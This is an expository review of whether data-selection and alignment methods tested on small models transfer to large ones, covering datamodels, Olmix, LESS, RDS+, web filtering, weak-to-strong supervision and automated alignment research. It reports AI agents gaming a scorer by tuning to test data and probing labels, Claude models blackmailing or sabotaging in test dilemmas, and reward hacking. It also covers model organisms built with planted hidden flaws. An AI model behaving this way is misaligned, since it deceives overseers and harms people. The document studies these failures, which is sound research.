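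They also asked whether individual training examples matter in the same way to small and large models, using *datamodels*. A datamodel predicts the loss on one test example *z* from the set *D* of training examples used:

predicted loss on *z* = Σ τᵢ, summing over every example *i* in *D*

The weight τᵢ is the estimated effect on the loss of including example *i*. If three images have weights of −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, a model trained on the first two should have a loss 0.4 lower than one trained on the first and third. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the weights from small image classifiers with TRAK, the gradient method described earlier. They then trained the largest classifier on random subsets of the data and measured the rank correlation between its actual and predicted losses.

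On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 when the weights came from the largest classifier itself and 0.19 when they came from one a thousand times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the weights came from classifiers more than a thousand times smaller. The images that most helped or harmed a prediction also largely overlapped across sizes. The small classifier was nearly as good a source of weights as the large one, but neither predicted the effect of a training set well. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low correlations to weak estimation methods and to random variation between training runs.

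Choosing individual examples for a language model required a larger proxy than ranking whole datasets. Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels to pick training text for the 760-million-parameter model, and their selections beat random ones with every proxy they tried, down to 125 million parameters. But the gain began to shrink when the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's. Losses that agree across a 175-fold difference in compute therefore don't guarantee that example selection will work equally well across the same range.

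### Mixing the data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that led DataDecide, used small proxy models to choose the data mixture for Olmo 3, its family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers train a "swarm" of small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts each test result from the proportions, and search for the proportions with the best predicted average.

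Proxies with 1 million parameters had a rank correlation of 0.73 with 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. The correlation rose to about 0.89 for proxies with 15 million parameters and stayed there for larger ones. RegMix had recommended 1-million-parameter proxies, but Chen and colleagues found that the model in its public code had closer to 15 million, so the two findings mostly agree. They chose proxies with 30 million parameters, each trained on 3 billion tokens.

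The number of proxies needed grew in proportion to the number of domains, and three times the number of domains, plus three, was enough. For 24 domains, that is 75 small runs. Together they use about 7 per cent as much compute as one 1-billion-parameter run on 100 billion tokens.

The mixture predicted to score best for the 30-million-parameter models was not the best at 1 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues got a better large model by adding a penalty for moving away from the sources' natural proportions, even though this made the predicted score worse. Searching hard for the optimum favors mixtures whose predicted scores are inflated by errors in the fitted formula and quirks of the small models. Tuning a method to one benchmark causes a similar problem. A proxy can therefore be reliable for comparing a few reasonable mixtures but less reliable for finding an extreme one.

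Datasets also change while a model is in development. Chen and colleagues simulated five rounds of changes that ended with 64 domains. They kept the old proportions among the domains that had not changed and recalculated only the rest. The final 1-billion-parameter model did 11.6 per cent better than one trained on the natural proportions. This method achieved 95 per cent of the gain from recalculating everything, with 74 per cent fewer proxy runs.

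Some choices for Olmo 3 also relied on transfer from one dataset to another. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team began choosing the mixture before it had finished its web data, so it ran the first round on DCLM's web data and expected the preferences to carry over to its own data.

### The distance to a frontier run

A 1-billion-parameter run in DataDecide took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵, or 14,000 times as many. DataDecide's 80 per cent figure covers a roughly 50-fold increase in compute, so a developer who relied on it for a frontier model would be extrapolating much further than the experiment did. The correlations for Olmo 3's proxies also stop at 1 billion parameters, which is smaller than either version of the finished model. DoReMi's 8-billion-parameter test is the largest described here, but it compared mixtures from only a few proxies with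 one baseline.

Developers can reduce the risk by testing the few datasets that did best in small runs at intermediate sizes, but only if the small runs haven't already eliminated the best dataset. That could happen when a dataset's value depends on scale. Yuan and colleagues found domains whose ranking reversed when the amount of training data grew tenfold, and how strict a quality filter should be also depends on compute.

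## Data selection rules that change with scale, 2024–2026

In instruction tuning, some selection methods fall further behind random selection when the pool grows to millions of examples. In pretraining, the best share of web data to keep seems to rise with compute, and one set of experiments suggests that it eventually reaches 100 per cent.

### Choosing examples for instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning* trains a pretrained model on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, introduced a method of that name for picking the examples that would most improve a particular skill:

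1. Fine-tune a model briefly on a random 5 per cent of the pool, saving a snapshot after each of four passes.
2. At each snapshot, compute the parameter update that each example in the pool would produce, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute compressed gradients for a handful of examples of the target task.
4. Score every example in the pool by how well its updates line up with the task's gradients, and keep the top 5 per cent.

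The score of an example *z* for a target task *t* is

score(*z*) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇*L*(*t*, *wᵢ*), Γ(*z*, *wᵢ*))

where *wᵢ* is the *i*th snapshot, ηᵢ the learning rate at that point, and Γ the gradient after the optimizer has rescaled it. Unlike an influence function, the score has no inverse Hessian. It estimates how much a training step on *z* would lower the loss on *t*. LESS uses the cosine because short answers tend to have larger gradients, so plain products pick too many of them.

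LESS selected training examples from a pool of about 270,000. Llama 2 7B averaged 49.3 on three tests when trained on the selected examples, compared with 46.0 when trained on the same number of random examples. Across three models, the gain on a single test ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 points when the same model was used for both selection and training. Skipping the first step of the method removed nearly all of the gain. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor.

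One of the baselines was representation-based data selection (RDS), which looks for examples whose activations resemble those of the target examples. It did worse than random choice on all three tests. A year later, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, reported that a modified version, RDS+, beat LESS and everything else they tried. RDS+ summarises a text of *L* tokens as

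*v* = Σ *wᵢhᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = *i*/(1 + 2 + … + *L*)

where *hᵢ* is the list of last-layer activations at token *i*. For a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens count for more because a language model reads from left to right, so only their activations can reflect most of the text. The target examples then take turns, each adding the most similar example that is still in the pool.

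Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tests and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. They drew the examples either from a pool of 5.8 million, all the data considered for the open model Tülu 2, or from a random subset of 200,000. The table gives the average score on the seven tests.

| Method | Examples it favours | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | Activations like the target's | 46.4 | 50.5 |
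| LESS | Gradients like the target's | 44.2 | – |
| NV-Embed | Meaning like the target's, by a ready-made text-matching model | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR | The same, by another such model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, balanced | Equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random | None | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | Answers that the question does little to predict | 38.7 | 35.8 |
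| Top perplexity | Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Ivison and colleagues write that four of seven methods got worse with the larger pool, but they did not run LESS on it because that would have taken too much compute. Two of the four declines are no bigger than the decline for balanced random choice, and each method other than random choice had only one run. Only IFD and top perplexity clearly declined. Selecting 10,000 examples means taking the top 5 per cent of the small pool but the top 0.2 per cent of the large one. This probably explains the declines, because scores that extreme are more likely to come from a flaw in the scoring rule than from a good example.

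RDS+ gained 4.1 points from the larger pool, which had 29 times as many examples. About 85 per cent of that gain came from two of the seven tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and AlpacaEval (open-ended chat). Scores on the other five rose by between 0.2 and 2.6 points.

RDS lost to LESS in 2024 and won in 2025, but the new way of averaging activations doesn't explain the change. Using only the last token's activations, as the earlier study did, lowered the average score on the small pool from 46.4 to 45.4, which was still higher than LESS's score. The two studies also differed in their tests, in how they combined scores from several target examples, and in whether they fine-tuned all the model's parameters. Ivison and colleagues tuned RDS+ on the same small-pool tests shown in the table, which gave it some advantage there.

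### When selection is worth its compute

Scoring a large pool takes far more compute than training on a small selection from it. By Ivison and colleagues' formula, scoring 5.8 million examples with RDS+ takes as much compute as training on 1.9 million. For a selection of 10,000, scoring therefore takes almost 200 times as much compute as training. In their experiments, RDS+ beat random selection at equal compute only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. With 326,000, it came within 0.1 points of training on the entire pool, using about 40 per cent of the compute.

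This qualifies a result from Yin and Rush (2024). According to Ivison and colleagues, that study found that common selection methods do worse than random selection when the compute used for selection is included. Yin and Rush had used a smaller pool and a single pass through the data. A method that needs too much compute to be worthwhile in a small experiment can therefore be worthwhile in a large one, much as ClassAct's small scorers were clearly worthwhile only with a large learner.

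RDS+ had a smaller lead over balanced random selection with a better model and a newer data pool. When a single set of 326,000 examples was selected for all seven tests, RDS+ scored 50.9 with Llama 2 7B and balanced random selection scored 47.5, a lead of 3.4 points. With Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples from the 4.8 million considered for Tülu 3, the scores were 76.1 and 74.7, a lead of 1.4 points.

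RDS+ also depends heavily on its target examples. When Ivison and colleagues replaced questions like those in the tests with questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, RDS+ still scored 50.4 on the Tülu 2 pool. They concluded that a good general set of questions could replace the real targets. But on the Tülu 3 pool, the same substitution lowered the score to 67.3, 7.4 points below balanced random choice.

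### Selecting without a target task

A developer who wants a generally capable assistant has no single target to match. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of LESS, tested six selection methods in this setting. They picked 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million, and from about 440,000 English conversations in WildChat, then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. For comparison, they made five random selections from each pool.

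No method was significantly better than random choice on either pool. On OpenHermes, LESS scored below the worst of the five random selections with both models, but this was a hard test for LESS because its "target" was 1,000 random examples from the pool itself. The significance test was also weak. It compared scores across benchmarks whose results ranged from about 35 to over 80 per cent, so it was unlikely to detect a consistent gain of a point or two. On WildChat, a method called ZIP, which favours text that compresses poorly and so has little repetition, beat all five random selections by 1.0 points with Qwen2 and 0.2 with Llama 3.

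Variety seemed to matter more than the quality scores. Choosing the examples with the highest loss gave Llama 3 an average of 47.6 on OpenHermes. Sorting the pool into clusters first and taking the highest-loss examples from each raised the average to 52.5, close to the 53.0 from random choice. Taking the longest examples from each cluster raised it to 56.2. This advantage did not carry over to Qwen2, where the longest examples scored 58.2, within the range of the random selections.

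*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026) reported a similar result from a control experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, and scored the training examples by whether the written reasoning showed signs of checking and backtracking. Training on the top-scoring quarter gave 69.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.0 per cent for a random quarter. The researchers had predicted a gain of more than 2 points. Changing only the random seed had moved accuracy by as much as 7.7 points in the same project, so a single pair of runs could not have confirmed or ruled out a gain of that size.

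### How much of the web to keep

Pretraining data usually starts as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A filter scores each document and keeps the top share. Sorscher and colleagues had shown, by pruning image datasets, that the best examples to keep can depend on how many there are. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues argued that how strict a filter is should depend on compute. They studied models that match images with captions, in runs long enough to repeat the data. A strict filter leaves fewer examples, so a long run repeats each one more often, and the model learns less from each repetition. Longer runs therefore favour a looser filter.

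*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on each document at most once. Its filter, BETR, compares web documents with practice questions from standard benchmarks. BETR ranks a sample of 10 million documents by similarity to each question, then scores each document by its best rank for any question. A small, fast classifier learns to predict which documents score in the top tenth, and then scores the rest of the web.

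They applied BETR to Nemotron-CC, a collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, and trained models on the top 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent. The best share, as a percentage of tokens, followed

*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25

where *C* is the training compute in operations. Ten times as much compute therefore raises the best share by a factor of 1.8. The table compares the formula with the best of the four shares they tested, according to their fitted curves.

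| Compute (operations) | Share predicted by the formula | Best tested share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4.0% | 3% |
| 10²¹ | 7.1% | 3% or 10% |
| 10²² | 12.6% | 10% |
| 10²³ | 22.5% | 30% |

The runs compared only four shares, too few to tell whether the best share is 20 or 30 per cent. They also stopped at 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The trend was much weaker when Mizrahi and colleagues kept model size fixed and only trained for longer, as developers do when they want a smaller model that takes less compute to run.

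If the formula held at larger compute budgets, the best share of the collection to keep would be 71 per cent at 10²⁵ operations, about the compute used for *DeepSeek-V4*-Pro, and 100 per cent at 4 × 10²⁵. Keeping everything would still mean training on processed text rather than the raw web, because Nemotron-CC had already been cleaned and deduplicated, and nearly a third of it is text that language models had rewritten. Mizrahi and colleagues also warn that a different curve may fit better as the share approaches 100 per cent.

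Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, looked for the same trend with a more common kind of filter and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suggest that extrapolation explains the disagreement. That is a fair objection to the 30 per cent figure, but most of the shift from 3 to 10 per cent happened within the range that Mizrahi and colleagues tested. The runs that Nait Saada and colleagues list used between about 6 × 10¹⁸ and 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Over that range, the formula predicts only a rise from 2 to 7 per cent, which noise in the test scores could easily hide.

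Their filter trains a classifier to tell a small, trusted collection from ordinary web text, then keeps the documents that look most like the trusted ones. An ideal classifier gives a document the score

*s* = *p*_good / (*p*_good + *p*_web)

where the two terms are how likely the document is in each collection. A document that is equally likely in both scores 0.5, even if it is very typical of the trusted collection. One that is a quarter as likely in the trusted collection, but ten times rarer still on the web, scores 0.91. The filter therefore mostly works by avoiding typical web text. It can also pick up accidental differences, as it did when one trusted collection had unusually short documents and the classifier came to treat shortness as quality. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using such filters to remove bad text at scale, not to find a tiny set of excellent documents.

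### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset would give the lowest loss if compute were unlimited. The full web pool they wanted to study has 240 trillion tokens, so they worked with a random sample of 670 million and applied five standard filters to it. For each dataset, they varied the number of parameters and training steps, repeating the data as needed, and compared the lowest losses.

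| Dataset | Share of the sample kept | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 670 million |
| Documents with common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Documents without much repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Documents in English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules, which include the three above | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

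The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered ones, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models from 330 million parameters up to 1 billion, the largest size in this comparison, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered one. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on cleaned web text, educational pages and synthetic textbooks, which should have favoured the filtered data.

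Much of the effect could come from scarcity, since a strict filter leaves very little data to train a large model. Mohri and colleagues tested this by increasing DCLM-Baseline from 14 million to 100 million tokens, but it still did worse.

The researchers also added deliberately bad documents to the unfiltered sample. Documents made of random strings barely harmed the larger models, and web documents with their words in random order helped. A model with 330 million parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens, reached a lower loss with the scrambled documents than without them, unless they outnumbered the originals eight to one. A model can still learn from scrambled text because related words stay close together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France.

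A simple linear model suggests why size matters. Suppose that useful text and junk text are separate tasks with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in descending order, and that the model has room for *r* of them. If the inputs for the tasks don't overlap, the lowest possible loss is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

If the junk has strength 4 and the useful text strength 3, a model that can learn only one task learns the junk and has a loss of 9 on the useful text. A model that can learn both has no loss, so removing the junk helps only the first model. A transformer is far more complicated, but the result roughly matches the experiments.

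False statements are different, because a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if that claim appears often in its training data. Mohri and colleagues used a language model to check web documents related to questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics. In each subject, documents supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

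### From a small sample to the whole web

Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered data with data filtered by the RefinedWeb rules, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. As the sample grew, it took much more training for unfiltered data to outperform filtered data. A 1-billion-parameter model did better with unfiltered data after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes, and an 80-million-parameter model never did better with unfiltered data on the largest sample.

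By extending these trends, they estimate that the whole 240-trillion-token pool would beat its RefinedWeb-filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. They got similar answers assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and assuming four passes through the data, but the two assumptions imply quite different models. The first implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes, and the second about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates extrapolate from samples 24,000 times smaller than the pool and cover only one filter. A better filter might stay ahead for longer.

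According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than one ten-thousandth of the estimated 10³⁰. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of runs with 10²⁹ operations by 2030 and expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited. Their work is therefore a reason to test looser filters on current frontier models, not to stop filtering. The crossover is also very uncertain, even allowing for the cleaner data in Nemotron-CC, because Mizrahi and colleagues' formula implies 4 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10³⁰. Mohri and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models, the design that *DeepSeek-V4* uses, or check whether the advantage survives the later stages of training.

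## Alignment methods developed on small or artificial models, 2025–2026

Alignment research tries to make AI models behave as their developers intend. Most of its methods change how a model is trained, and researchers often develop them on small open models. Laboratories have rarely published tests of whether these methods also work on production models. One exception is a test of a method for supervising a strong model with a weaker one.

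### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. *Weak-to-strong supervision* imitates this problem with two models. A weak model labels the training data, making mistakes, and a strong model trains on those labels. Ideally, the strong model ends up as good as if it had trained on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how close it comes:

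PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and *c* is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose *w* is 60 per cent and *c* is 80. If *s* is 65, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. If *s* is below 60, the PGR is negative. An error of one percentage point in *s* changes the PGR by 0.05 in this example and by more when the gap between *w* and *c* is smaller, so the measure is noisy when the gap is small.

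*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used AI agents to search for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, both from the Qwen family, and the task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents worked 800 hours in total and could invent new methods. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste.

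The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so could tune their methods to the test data. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out some of the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. It relied on the strong model's judgements before training, and these were much less accurate for code.

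### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat answers. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders.
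2. Combine its preferences with the weak model's confidence to estimate which weak labels are wrong, and correct them.
3. Train the strong model on the corrected labels, use its new predictions to correct them again, and repeat.

The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the model's preferences in the first step were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect this is because they made the model answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They tried only one idea, so the trial doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work on a production model.

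Model size may not have been the main problem. A method had already failed on code with the small models for a similar reason, and the Sonnet 4 trial changed the data as well as the model. Anthropic's broader explanation is that the agents exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. Searching only on small models can also miss good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones.

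### Fixes for ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) found better transfer, though to settings closer to those in which the methods were developed. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one alignment failure, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An agent could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these results using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement and gives zero if a method fails to improve one of the benchmarks. For example, a method that closes 80, 50 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks scores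 34 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 47 per cent.

The researchers rejected methods that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The table shows what share of the gap the winning methods closed on the small models, and which larger models the researchers tried them on next.

| Failure | Small model | Gap closed | Larger model | Size ratio |
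|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
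| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B | 2 |

For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gain persisted on the larger models, four of which came from a different family. The researchers used this benchmark to choose which method to try on the larger model, so its results are slightly favourable. Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tests another over several turns of conversation, gave a cleaner check because nobody had used it to choose the methods. In the Petri tests, the methods reduced nearly all the failures at both model sizes.

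These comparisons are with an untrained model, which is a weak baseline. They show that the fixes still work on models up to 4.7 times larger, but not that the best fix for a small model is also the best for a large one. The largest model in the table is still much smaller than a production model. The human baseline is also hard to interpret. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

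Working on several benchmarks at once seems to matter for whether a method transfers to others. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On three others, it closed 69.4 per cent of the gap, closed 2.0 per cent, and widened it by 11.9 per cent. They repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks, one per team. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

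The methods' ranking on the benchmarks only roughly predicted their ranking in the audit. On Petri's ten-point scale for dishonesty, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5. The method that ranked first on the benchmarks scored 5.7 and one from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, a difference within the noise. The lowest-ranked method had slightly improved benchmark results but scored 8.1 in the audit, significantly worse than the untrained model.

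### Searching on the large model itself

Chen and colleagues also ran a search for training data directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score across all ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent.

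The agent developed the fix on the large model, so this result is not evidence of transfer from small models. The agent also chose its data using the kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent score, so that score may overstate how well the fix works elsewhere. Anthropic says the researchers did not test whether the improvement persists after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Searching for methods on larger models avoids the question of transfer but takes much more compute. In a search on an open model with 32 billion parameters, twelve agents had eight processors each for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours in total. They submitted 341 trained models, an average of about 47 processor-hours per model, including any idle time. The small-model study used half an hour of training per method.

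That search also showed how easily a model can look safer by becoming less helpful. One model scored 48.0 per cent on a combined measure of the ten failures, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model they accepted scored 21.6 per cent.

These studies cover failures that are easy to score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much of alignment research has no clear test, and that automating it with AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

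### Test models with a planted flaw

To test an auditing tool, researchers need a model whose flaw they already know. They often make one, called a *model organism*, by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a narrow set of examples, such as documents that all repeat the same false facts. The versions of Claude with hidden objectives, described earlier, were used to test interpretability tools in the same way.

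Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such models can be unrealistically easy to diagnose. They ran each model on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = average of (*h*_after − *h*_before)

The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating δ into tokens produced words such as "culinary", and adding δ to the activations made the model write about cakes.

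The study tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw these results and asked each model five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39 per cent of cases, even with 50 questions. With the results but no questions, the agent succeeded in 82 per cent of cases.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the δ direction, three models they examined became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of them became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, even at a tenth of the amount of fine-tuning data. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject,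 but the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest Llama model.

Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A tool that finds a planted flaw may therefore do much worse on a flaw that emerged during ordinary training. Using a larger test model would not solve this, since the traces also appeared at 32 billion parameters. The traces could also distort comparisons between tools, because a tool that reads activations can benefit from them more than one that only queries the model.

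### Training on cases like the test

A safety benchmark becomes less informative if developers train on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of them. They fine-tuned the model on several datasets of good behaviour.

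| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good decisions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on it but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice data looks much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to talk it through. Training on this data worked as well on the test with 28 times less text, and gave the best overall result on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal, since the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left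 out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

Production models showed a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training data, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

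Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements. Those models also received other changes to their safety training, so it is hard to say how much each method contributed. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller Sonnet and Haiku models and caution that they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

Another of these methods trains a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Training on both lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that document training failed in a simple open environment where models learn to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. This reward hacking made the models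 misbehave more widely, and training on documents beforehand did not prevent it, although behavioural tests suggested that the models had absorbed the intended belief. The two results are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had said they did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

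## What the record means for judging safety techniques early

Researchers usually have to decide whether a safety technique is worth developing before anyone can try it on a frontier model. They rely partly on *research taste*, the judgement of which ideas will work before there is decisive evidence. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the blogger agarriga describes it as an immediate scepticism or excitement about an idea, learned through repeated contact with results. After spending years on Bayesian machine learning because the mathematics was attractive, agarriga came to distrust methods that offer a lot of theory and promise but no impressive results. A partial exception, agarriga says, is the theory of infinitely wide networks, which led to µP, a way of tuning settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one.

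Researchers with good track records still disagree about which models to study first.

### The case for toy models

In a toy task, a researcher can try to explain the whole network. *AlgZoo*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing such explanations. ARC's strict standard requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its parameters, without running the network on sample inputs.

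One of these networks has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and gives the position of the second-largest, which here is simply the smaller. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. If the numbers are *a* and then *b*, its two hidden units end up as

*h*₁ = ReLU(*b* − *a*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*a* − *b*)

The first position scores *h*₁ − *h*₂, which equals *b* − *a*, and the second scores *a* − *b*. For 3 and then 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. The trained network does almost the same, but for some inputs it weights the two numbers unequally, by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this imbalance to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

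This kind of understanding has been hard to extend even to networks with a few hundred parameters. ARC more or less fully understands a 32-parameter network that does the same task with three numbers, but not a 432-parameter network that does it with ten. Researchers worked out roughly what 5 of the larger network's 16 hidden units compute; one, for example, stores the largest number seen before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the partial explanation was not enough to estimate the network's 95.3 per cent accuracy.

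ARC concludes that researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models. Language models can easily do the same tasks as these models, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain a network with a few hundred parameters. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years could instead conclude that full understanding will arrive too late to help.

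Toy models can also produce ideas that would be hard to find in a large model. Elhage and colleagues could show when superposition appears because they controlled how often each feature occurred, and the idea led to sparse autoencoders. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, similarly argues for training small models whose circuits are unusually simple. A well-known 2022 circuit in GPT-2 had over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the small models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The author accepts that this method cannot scale to frontier models, but expects that researchers would learn from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

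### The case for real models

Neel Nanda, who helped work out how a one-layer transformer adds, considers it a crucial mistake to develop elegant hypotheses on toy models and never check them in real language models. The addition work shows why, since the periods found in the toy network would have been wrong for Llama. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that researchers who choose toy problems to illustrate a method often hope someone else will put it to use.

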